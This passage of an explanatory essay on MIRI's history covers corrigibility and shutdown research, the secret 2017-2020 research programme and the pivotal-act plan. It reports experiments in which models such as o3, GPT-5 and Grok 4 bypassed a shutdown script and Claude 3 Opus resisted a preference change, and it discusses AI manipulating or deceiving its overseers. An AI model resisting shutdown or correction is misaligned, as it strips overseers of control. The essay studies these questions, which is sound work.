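which is 1 when an agent chooses evenly between two lengths, about 0.47 when it picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 when it always picks the same one.

In small grid worlds they had not seen in training, the agents were 11% or 17% more useful than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the training method. "Useful" here means collecting a large share of the coins available in a life of the chosen length, so it doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short life. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reported that the order of the options had partly driven some of the language-model results. The researchers repeated those experiments with larger models and randomly ordered options, and found that four fine-tuned models still showed the pattern in unfamiliar contexts.

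These experiments show that gradient descent can teach the pattern to fairly small models. It is still unknown whether the pattern would survive in a planner as capable as the one Yudkowsky has in mind. The question of successors is also open. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a website about alignment, requires the AI to want to preserve its off-switch even if it can modify itself. Thornley's agent has no such aim. He has argued that it would at least give up nothing to build disobedient successors in secret, so people would probably notice them and could train the agent not to build them. That makes the agent safer, but it doesn't satisfy the fourth condition of 2015.

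### Would the agent listen?

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about catastrophes, because the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop would give an agent evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cared at all about human wishes would take that into account. It might also care about having disobeyed. Thorstad admits that his dog sometimes disobeys him, but points out that this is far from catastrophic.

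This answers a weaker problem than MIRI's, because it concerns only shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe and assumes that the AI cares about what people want. Corrigibility was meant to protect people when developers had failed to make the AI care about that. The AI that drugs people to satisfy them could hear every protest and still believe it was doing what they wanted. Thorstad fairly complains that researchers who expect future systems to care so little about people need to argue for that assumption, and Thornley's theorem doesn't provide that argument.

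Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals will favor carrying on. Thorstad replies that an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. This is a good answer for ordinary new situations, but Yudkowsky worries about ways of thinking that appear only once an AI is much more intelligent. Neither Krakovna and Kramar's model nor Thorstad's example resolves that worry.

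### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, takes almost the opposite approach to Thornley. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It would fetch coffee only as a way of serving that objective. In his overview, *0. CAST*, Harms warns against making corrigibility one desirable property among many, because the AI's other goals would then give it reasons to circumvent its corrigibility.

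The conflict of 2015 disappears because the AI has no separate *U*ₙ for the shutdown button to interrupt. It would also have a reason to repair a broken button and build obedient successors. But this approach changes the original problem, which was to make an agent with some other, possibly mistaken, goal accept correction. It also assumes developers can get this one goal right. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what it means to empower people might defend that idea as firmly as any other goal. Harms, who has since written about flaws in his own proposal, told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that there had been essentially no experimental work on it.

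In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest making shutdown the AI's goal. An AI that escaped human control and reached its off-switch would then press it rather than do harm. Their proposal deliberately gives up condition 3. Soares and colleagues objected that such an AI might threaten or manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem.

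### Proofs about the original problem

Some formal work supports MIRI's pessimism about agents that maximize a single number. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, one action shuts the agent down, with zero reward from then on, and another permanently replaces its rewards with a number more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. Because of the second action, the result applies only to agents that want a high reward however they get it. An agent that cared about titanium cubes themselves, rather than the number used to count them, might see no point in taking that action.

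The same line of work suggests keeping safety separate from performance and always putting it first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also departs from ordinary utility. It models a robot that tries to satisfy a person who tells it both what to do and whether to shut down. The robot must never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want, and its preferences about shutdown must be independent of its other preferences. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values outrank others completely, so no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for disobeying. But the model assumes that the robot aims to satisfy human preferences, and developers would first have to give it that aim.

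*Corrigibility Transformation* comes closest to answering the question as MIRI posed it. It turns a given goal into a version that accepts changes and shutdown, and reports that this version meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 and that an extension for successors addresses condition 4. If so, Yudkowsky's 2021 remark no longer holds for the simple model, in which programmers can write down the agent's goal and know that it will pursue exactly that. His claim about capable trained systems could still be true, since nobody writes down the goals of those systems.

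### Experiments on language models

Some existing AI systems resist being changed or shut down. The book's supplement cites a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, as MIRI's argument had long predicted. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script and continued in 88% to 95% of runs.

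The researchers had told the models to finish the problems but had not told them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen.

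Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from conflicting instructions rather than a settled aim of staying on. This counts against the idea that any capable system will resist being switched off, but only weakly against Yudkowsky's claim, because the models had little to gain by resisting and no long-term plan to protect. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, in which carrying on did no harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is meant to broaden such tests by turning any record of an AI's actions into a shutdown test.

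## The undisclosed research programme of 2017 to 2020

In 2017, with corrigibility still unsolved, MIRI began looking for a way to build AI that its makers would understand from the start, without relying on gradient descent. This was its largest research effort for about three years. MIRI published almost none of the technical content, so most of what outsiders know comes from an announcement in November 2018, a verdict on the work in December 2020 and the recollections of a few people who worked there.

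### What MIRI was looking for

The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to Soares, Fallenstein began a forerunner of the work around 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. At least one other strand drew on approaches that Soares had been considering that year.

The most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimization, the search for whatever scores best by some measure. Gradient descent is useful because it is general. Engineers can use it to train a network to translate or play Go without knowing how to do either themselves. MIRI wanted an equally general method that was much easier to inspect and direct, even if it was slower or harder to use. Soares wrote that MIRI's algorithms would not recognize cats in photographs anytime soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical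 use in the work.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent. Early AI programs used handwritten symbols and rules that people could read, but the programs contained only what somebody had thought to put in. Neural networks learn far more, in a form that nobody can read. MIRI hoped for transparency without going back to handwritten rules or abandoning everything that networks do.

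Finally, it planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Soares didn't describe the experiments, but he told potential recruits that the work might help show whether one can limit, without loopholes, how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Such a limit could help with the hidden optimizers that worried Demski and Garrabrant, since a part of the system that could hardly search would be unlikely to contain a capable planner.

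MIRI did not think improving existing networks would be enough. Soares expected that even if researchers made them much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and a reader named Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. Steiner thought any program that recognizes cats has to be complicated, and doubted that a different design would change that. Steiner suggested it might help to build the program from reusable parts, each about as big as one human thought, with few connections between them. Nobody replied. Steiner had found a serious difficulty, since the amount a system knows can by itself make the system hard to understand, however it was built. MIRI may have had an answer, but it had just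 announced that it would not share technical details.

### Haskell and the search for engineers

Agent Foundations researchers mostly proved theorems. In the new programme they also built software to test their intuitions, and tools for quickly trying one idea after another.

MIRI's researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which every function has a type describing its inputs and outputs. The computer checks that these types fit together before the program runs. Type theory is the mathematics behind these checks, and some versions are expressive enough that writing a program of the right type amounts to proving a theorem. Soares wrote that staff often thought about their code in these terms. He promised recruits clear feedback from questions like "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

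These tools suited a project that aimed to build systems people could reason about. But a type check shows only that a program fits its description, not that the description captures what matters about alignment. MIRI still had to judge that by argument.

Programmers could now contribute, so MIRI hoped to speed up the work by hiring them. Time seemed short because, as MIRI had noted in 2017, AI research was attracting more money and probably more talented people. MIRI wanted programmers as good as Google's best, but they didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning, and some of those it hired knew no Haskell. It also ran workshops of four and a half days for computer scientists who might want to work on AI risk, together with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

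Buck Shlegeris, who did most of the technical interviews, said hiring had gone more slowly than he expected because MIRI had come to prefer internships or trials before offering full-time jobs. He also worked on the secret research, which he described in 2019 only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing related things.

Edward Kmett, a MIRI researcher well known among Haskell programmers, worked mostly "around the edges" of its projects. He looked for obstacles he could remove in related research, offered software libraries, and helped with the secret work when it touched on something he knew about. Some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work in secret, because it needed much more outside feedback. He enjoyed the arrangement and thought both he and MIRI had gained from it.

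### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In the same November 2018 announcement, MIRI said that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction yet to the worry that openness in AI research could be dangerous.

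MIRI expected secrecy to make its research faster, because writing for outsiders takes time. Soares thought few outsiders would benefit from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations. Soares didn't want to press MIRI's ideas on anyone until they were closer to that form.

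He also thought that publishing made it harder for researchers to think. They knew that an idea about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, so many of them avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked through. Soares had noticed this in himself. At retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions confidential, researchers reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. These reports are some evidence that secrecy helped, but they don't show that the researchers discovered more.

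Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger that publishing MIRI's research could advance AI. The first was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. For example, the square root of a number between 2 and 2.01 lies between 1.414 and 1.418. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make any calculation faster. The second was probability theory, which can't recognize a cat by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should publish its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might do harm if they were more like probability theory.

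Nobody could tell in advance which kind a discovery would be. Soares thought the risk was smaller if AGI was close, because other people would then have little time to use MIRI's ideas. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. The danger was also easier to see than it had been for logical induction, since a new optimization method as general as gradient descent might be a new way to build powerful AI.

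The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who studied ways to align AI built with existing methods, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed to exempt his research. According to a comment on his post, a research program should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be.

### The costs that MIRI accepted

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. Researchers elsewhere would learn less from MIRI, and MIRI would get useful criticism from them less often. It would also have to spend time and effort keeping secrets. He planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining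 drawbacks in full, including the loss of outside criticism. He still thought that, on balance, the policy would speed up the research significantly.

Some readers of Bensinger's post were sympathetic. Ben Pace thought secrecy was bad for building a field of alignment research but made sense for an organization concentrating on its own progress. Another reader reported a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defenses in public because doing so could give attackers ideas.

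Others worried about how nondisclosure would affect people outside MIRI. A student planning a dissertation on AI with limited aims didn't want to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers prepare by reading existing work, and suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe.

John Maxwell described a practice at NASA, where three teams write the same software separately and the finished system follows the majority vote of the three programs. Each program will have bugs, but all three are unlikely to have the same one. He thought several independent teams working on AI safety would likewise be unlikely to miss the same fatal flaw. A secret project could still be one of those teams, but the others could not check its ideas for flaws.

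### "Largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and over the next year its senior staff became more pessimistic. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the part of the work he had been most excited about, the search for a practical alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed".

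He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. They had lost hope partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Their decision about how to spend their time didn't show that the idea could never work.

Soares was unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might just be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. More than one of these could be true. The reason matters to anyone thinking of trying again. If MIRI's execution was to blame, another team could succeed with the same ideas. If the theory was wrong, better programmers would only fail sooner. Even a good team with a sound theory might need more time than it had if the subject itself was the obstacle.

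Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. They thought they might save the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how they had done the research. But trying to do so would leave them less time to look for a better plan.

MIRI split up the staff who had been working on the programme. Some left because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI hadn't settled on a new strategy and was considering whether to host several approaches, commit to a single new one, or carry over some of the programme's theories in another form.

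The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020 MIRI largely moved out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together. They felt that they were getting feedback sooner and putting more effort into experiments that could settle important questions. MIRI described its turn away from the 2017 programme as the biggest change of direction that resulted. Its leaders therefore seem to have had some experimental evidence for the change, but they didn't publish the experiments.

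MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. This was above its forecast of about $6.8 million, mostly because of the expense of moving staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. These figures cover the whole organization, including its public research and administration. MIRI called the programme its largest focus of the previous few years but didn't say how much of its spending went to it. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were firmer.

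### What outsiders can learn from it

Someone who now wants to build an AI that doesn't depend on gradient descent can learn from MIRI that a group of capable people worked on this for about three years and lost hope, but not which algorithms the group tried or where these broke down. They might therefore spend years repeating the same mistakes. They also can't work out which of Soares's three explanations is right, and neither could Soares, even though he had seen all the work.

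Secrecy most reduced the chance of finding out whether the theory was flawed. A mathematician who had never met anyone at MIRI could have found a mistake in a published theory, just as philosophers found gaps in functional decision theory. An outsider would have needed to know much more about the organization to tell whether MIRI managed its programmers badly.

It is also hard to know what MIRI meant by disappointing results. In 2018 Soares wrote that he and many of his colleagues had ideas about which short-term achievements would show progress, but he didn't list any. MIRI didn't say in the 2018 announcement or the 2020 update how many people worked on the programme. It could probably have published milestones and staff numbers without revealing anything useful to a company building AI.

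Years later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader suggested that even if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say roughly what kind of project each one was, how many hours it had taken and whether it was still going. Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, replied that fear of speeding up AI explained why MIRI kept research private, but not why it didn't publish full lists of results and budgets. He said MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. Some of the gaps in the record are therefore due to how MIRI prefers to work and have little to do with the danger of its ideas.

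MIRI has a reasonable case for continuing to keep the algorithms secret. An idea that didn't make AI safe might still make it more powerful, and in December 2020 some staff were still trying to rescue the work. MIRI also deserves credit for announcing the failure, since it could have let the programme end without outsiders noticing. But other people can't learn much from a failure if they know only that it happened.

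### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who had helped write the 2016 machine learning agenda, had left MIRI by the summer of 2017, so she saw only the beginning of the secrecy, more than a year before MIRI announced its policy. Her essay *Occupational Infohazards* is largely about a mental health crisis that she believed the secrecy had contributed to. In it, she wrote that MIRI had put keeping secrets ahead of making progress at a decent pace.

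According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have had to admit that it existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to Soares instead, and he would put people with similar projects in touch. If this was the rule, it cut researchers off from the colleagues best able to criticize their ideas.

Soares remembered it differently. He recalled that some researchers had wanted to work in private and kept arguing about whether to keep only their results private or also the names of the people on each project. He had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they would get back to work. Taylor replied that she remembered hearing the rule at a meeting and objecting to it, and that MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She was also told that some researchers had found it easier to say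 nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say.

Other people defended the rule as normal practice. Armies and intelligence agencies share secrets only with those who need them, even among trusted staff, so that one careless person can't reveal everything. Taylor answered that MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it, since knowing who had one would hardly help anybody build an AGI. This is a good objection to the rule as she remembered it, but it doesn't establish what the rule was.

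They also disagreed about a conversation on how close AGI was. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build it were probably already available, and that she should work out how they fitted together herself because it would be dangerous for him to explain. She thought this absurd, and took the 2020 update as confirmation that he had never had a workable design. Soares replied that he had not thought all the pieces were likely to be available, and had not expected either of them to produce a working design. As he remembered it, Taylor had been arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he had said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in print. She corrected her essay to include his denial, though she still thought her reading had been reasonable at the time. The failure of the 2017 programme is weak evidence on this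 point, because it aimed to find a way to build AI that people could align, which is harder than finding a way to build AI.

Taylor's most important criticism was that MIRI asked staff and donors to make sacrifices because its work might help save the world, but withheld the information they needed to judge whether that was likely and whether the secrecy was necessary. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's memory. She pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries did this by winning public contests with methods they kept secret. MIRI might not have been able to do anything similar, since Soares had said that its work produced few demonstrations. Its supporters had to rely largely on their trust in the people running it.

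### Was the "2020/2021" push the same project?

In the 2025 fundraiser discussion, a reader asked which of MIRI's projects had failed but still seemed justified. Sabien named "the research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project in which many people worked on one speculative idea. Sabien thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

Sabien may have meant the last stage of the 2017 programme, whose failure MIRI announced in the middle of that period. But the description doesn't fit that programme very well, because it had begun three years earlier and drew on several distinct ideas. Sabien could also have meant an attempt to rescue the earlier work, or one of the new experiments that staff turned to in late 2020. The available evidence doesn't settle which, so "essentially nothing" can't safely be taken as a verdict on the 2017 programme.

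Sabien, speaking personally and not for MIRI, also concluded that its projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision took charge, and that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones. MIRI had also, in Sabien's view, been fairly good at estimating the chances of success beforehand. In 2018 it published no such estimate for the programme and said only that it thought its approach had "a shot".

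## The plan for a minimal aligned AGI

In December 2017, while its programmers were looking for a kind of AI that people could understand, MIRI published an outline of how such an AI might help to keep the world safe. The outline was part of a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely have led to it, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at once. It left out many complications. In the resulting chain, each link depends on the next:

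1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do that, it needs a stable period in which to think, since anyone who rushed to fix one vision in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
3. To get a stable period, somebody first has to end the "acute risk period", when AGI could cause a catastrophe within decades.
4. They need a new technology that reduces the risk.
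5. The likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of specific science and engineering tasks.
6. Those systems have to be aligned, and their developers should give them no more capabilities than the tasks require.
7. A trustworthy project builds them. It has a lead over its rivals, and it understands how its system thinks.
8. It can understand the system because leading researchers deliberately steered towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

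MIRI hoped its own research would help steer AGI development toward designs that people could align. It wanted to study the gaps in existing theories of reasoning and choice, become less confused about which designs those were, and share what it learned with leading developers. Under this plan, a theorem about embedded agents would help save the world only if it eventually changed what kind of AI other people built.

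Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan of work. *Two Clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI also thought less likely routes to a good future deserved some resources.

### What "minimal" meant

A minimal aligned AGI is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for one limited, decisive task. At least two people misread this as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible. In a note added to MIRI's appeal, Rob Bensinger answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to the bare minimum. Every extra capability would be one more thing to align and add new ways to fail.

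Keeping the system weak was not meant to make up for bad design. A reader of *Two Clarifications* asked whether developers could leave a problem unsolved and run the system only at a scale where the problem would not appear. The reply was that developers who had to rely much on limiting scale with their first AGI would probably be "in a really bad state". The system should fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than they intended. It should also never search for solutions to problems nobody wants solved, which is safer than searching and failing for lack of hardware.

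MIRI calls the decisive task a pivotal act, an action that would stop anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. Curing cancer would not count, however many lives it saved, because another project could still build a dangerous AGI.

To illustrate the kind of alignment this needs, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AGI to put two strawberries on a plate and then stop, without causing a disaster. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry so exactly, so the AI would need abilities far beyond present science. The task tests whether developers can direct such a powerful AI at one narrow goal and have it do nothing else. The AI could pass without knowing much about what people value, but it would have to avoid harmful side effects and let people switch it off. MIRI had no solution to either problem.

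### A harmless task or everything humanity wants?

MIRI's earlier goal was more ambitious. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eli Tyre recalled that MIRI deliberately switched from designing an AI that would pursue CEV to designing a limited one that would do science and engineering. Tyre thought this happened around 2016 but wasn't confident of the date.

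Not everyone noticed the change. In 2022 Mitchell Porter commented on Yudkowsky's (2022) essay *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, where Bensinger had written that MIRI's leaders felt their past research had failed. This surprised Porter. He had thought that CEV was still the core of the strategy, that logical induction and decision theory were technical groundwork for it, and that MIRI wanted to base alignment on how human brains make decisions. On that view, the research still had many directions to explore.

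Bensinger replied that MIRI's research wasn't about CEV, and that people would have plenty of time to think about CEV once a limited AGI had ended the immediate danger. MIRI hoped that logical induction and functional decision theory were steps towards an idealized account of general problem-solving. They weren't meant as models of the brain, and such an account would matter even if people reasoned in some other way. Porter's mistake about the research was understandable, since a reader of *Two Clarifications* had already complained that MIRI had never explained why it stopped aiming directly for an AI that would run the long-term future.

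Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, doubted that the harmless task was the easier one. She thought that an agent's goal, defined as the one that best explains its behavior, is a natural concept and may have a short mathematical definition. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is more complex than it sounds, because the meaning of "undesirable" depends on a great deal of what people care about, and an AI would need to know all of that to tell which side effects to avoid.

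Yudkowsky replied that if people were machines that wanted paperclips and knew what paperclips were, they could indeed easily build another machine with the same goal. But people can't write down what they want. An AI would have to learn it from data gathered while it was still weak, then apply it to options nobody had considered. By then it could fool the people judging its answers, so their approval would no longer be evidence that it had understood them. He thought training an AI to pursue CEV under these conditions would be far harder than training it to be corrigible.

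Kosoy had a possible way around this. The AI would try to work out which programs the physical universe was running before the AI was switched on, and which of those programs were agents with goals. It would then serve those goals. Manipulating or harming people afterwards would gain it nothing, because it couldn't change which programs had been running earlier. Kosoy thought infra-Bayesian methods could define these ideas at least roughly.

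Bensinger granted that a limited task might be harder than CEV, but his main argument was that there wouldn't be time for CEV. He expected a project to have only months or a few years between learning how to build AGI and somebody else destroying the world, and he didn't believe anyone could get CEV working that quickly. A rushed attempt would also be more dangerous, because an AI that got CEV 95% right could cause suffering on an enormous scale. He thought a limited AI that was 95% right would pose much less of that risk, especially if it avoided modeling people. Kosoy hoped to do most of the work before anyone knew how to build AGI, which would make the last few years less important, so they disagreed partly about how much theory would be ready in advance. Neither had a working solution, and MIRI preferred the limited task even though it was also unsolved.

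### Should one project act for everyone?

Andrew Critch, who had helped write MIRI's 2016 agenda, thought that planning a pivotal act could itself do harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he considered AGI developers who intend to shut down every other AGI project by force, through sabotage or threats. Such a team would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its members would come to distrust each other as it grew. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would hurry and take more risks. If the team did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop it.

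Critch agreed with two premises of such plans: AGI could cause human extinction, and if other projects were free to continue after the first safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first project must therefore stop the others itself. Well before it had AGI, he argued, it would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could then help regulate AI. Critch wanted humanity to have ways of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI developers to prepare them.

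One reader replied that people who favor pivotal acts generally expect most organizations to remain unconcerned. It doesn't help them to say that the job belongs to the United Nations if they can't persuade it to act. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. Another suggested that every realistic strategy needs some technical and some political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. In a sequel, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, through many acts. This would take more coordination but might require less extreme risks.

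MIRI's 2017 list doesn't mention force. But in the document he wrote that November, Yudkowsky expected the operators of the first limited AGI to keep monitoring other projects and be able to stop them from doing anything that might destroy the world. The operators could also veto any use of AGI to enhance human intelligence or pursue CEV. Critch's objection to one group making decisions for everyone therefore applies to MIRI's plan, even if the group uses no violence.

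### A project fit to build it

Yudkowsky wrote that document for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published it only in May 2022, after several failed attempts at a version it was happy with. For each of six qualities, Yudkowsky described several levels of performance, from a token effort to one that he considered adequate or better:

| Quality | Token effort | Adequate |
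|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with real power opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger and would let technical leaders erase the system |
| Closure | Staff may keep dangerous discoveries unpublished, at some cost to their careers | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people know only what they need to |
| Security | "Random people are not allowed to wander through the building" | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
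| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders are committed to something like CEV in the long run and to not destroying humanity in the short run |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly understand that an AI won't automatically do what they want | A technical leader can invent new, deep safety measures and has nearly unlimited authority to apply them |
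| Resources | Enough money, researchers and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The project needed secrecy to keep its lead. Yudkowsky expected it to spend at least a year with an AGI that it couldn't yet align well enough for a pivotal act. During that time, anyone who got hold of the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Even without the code, a rival who learned the main ideas might need only a tenth of the labor to build a dangerous version.

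In 2017 Yudkowsky judged that no project came close. He thought DeepMind might have a chance if it became more secretive and secure, and put people with the right understanding in charge of a closed group. OpenAI seemed to him further behind in several ways. He considered alignment mindset the hardest quality to obtain, because people who lack it tend not to recognize it in others, and he knew of no instructions that would reliably produce it. He thought a new project would in practice have to trust him or Soares, though he did not entirely rule out one led by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

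This made Yudkowsky's standard hard for anyone else to apply. If only a few people can tell whether a company's technical leader thinks deeply enough about alignment, an outsider can't check this as easily as whether the company has guards in its server room. Yudkowsky may have been right about how rare this ability was, but MIRI's finding that no adequate project existed rested partly on its leaders' opinion of everyone else.

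Wei Dai made a broader objection in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* in December 2025. He argued that MIRI's plan around 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI, was bad even given what people knew then, and would have been bad even if alignment had proved easy. He thought a small team could miss hard-to-see dangers, including mistakes in its own philosophy. Dai had argued against the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute instead publicize the dangers of unsafe AI and study ways to enhance human intelligence.

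A commenter who had spent years working towards the later, limited version of the plan partly defended it. The commenter thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a team with a thoroughly checked solution might be right to go first. Dai replied that a small team working quickly and in secret can't check its work thoroughly. Cryptographers publish their security proofs for the whole field to attack, and have still found, years later, that some widely used systems were insecure because a proof had relied on a false assumption. The commenter objected that this argument would count against trusting any system, when experts do sometimes build systems they have good reason to consider secure. Dai said he would worry less if thousands of leading researchers had examined a design for years, but the plan's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out.

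Dai's side of this exchange is stronger when applied to the 2017 version. MIRI wanted the project closed so that rivals couldn't steal its ideas, but this would also have kept out most of the people who might find a fatal mistake. Dai also doubted that there was a suitable task for a limited AGI. If it destroyed everyone's AI chips, for instance, people would start making new ones the next day. According to Dai, the act Yudkowsky really had in mind was different from this common example and remained secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have worked.

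Another commenter accepted most of Dai's criticisms but thought they would apply to any project, because if MIRI had held back, somebody else would eventually have built the machine with the same hidden dangers and concentration of power. Others argued about the word "race". One said that people can work on alignment as fast as possible, and cooperatively, without trying to finish before others. The reply was that MIRI had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build AGI, so its own work had not been cooperative.

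### How the plan came apart

The plan needed a kind of AI that people could understand, and MIRI's own attempt to find one had largely failed by the end of 2020. The rest of the field was moving towards neural networks trained by gradient descent. This can't have been a complete surprise, because in a conversation about MIRI's strategy recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), one participant had predicted that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that it would look very different from anything designed for safety from the beginning. MIRI's hope in 2017 therefore required the leading developers not to take what was probably the fastest route.

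MIRI had also said that those developers needed to understand their system well enough to explain which problem each part solved and why the parts together were safe and effective. They would write down and check every assumption behind this explanation, and make no change that would leave them unable to explain the system. In September 2021, in a discussion that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky said he expected developers to face "a completely inscrutable model" instead, one that would kill everyone if they made it more powerful. He praised Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the inner workings of neural networks, for attempting something important, but expected him to achieve too little too late. Yudkowsky thought the field would have pretty pictures of a pattern in layer 47 when it needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill people.

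No adequate project had appeared either. Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he had a few ideas he might test in machine learning, but he would need a sizable closed project full of trustworthy people, and he knew of none. Someone suggested that it shouldn't be impossible to find five such people and enough computing power. Yudkowsky was willing to consider Redwood Research, a new safety organization, though it had not yet shown that it could build AI at the level of the leading companies.

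The last difficulty was that the first group to build AGI would have too short a lead. Yudkowsky expected a second group to build one between three months and two years later, and thought that aligning a system powerful enough to stop the second group would take longer than that. One participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would build one eagerly because they didn't expect it to be dangerous. Another participant suggested using AI only to speed up work that people could check. Yudkowsky thought such AIs would be too weak to save the world, and that a rival who took the easy route would win by the equivalent of fifty years of ordinary research.

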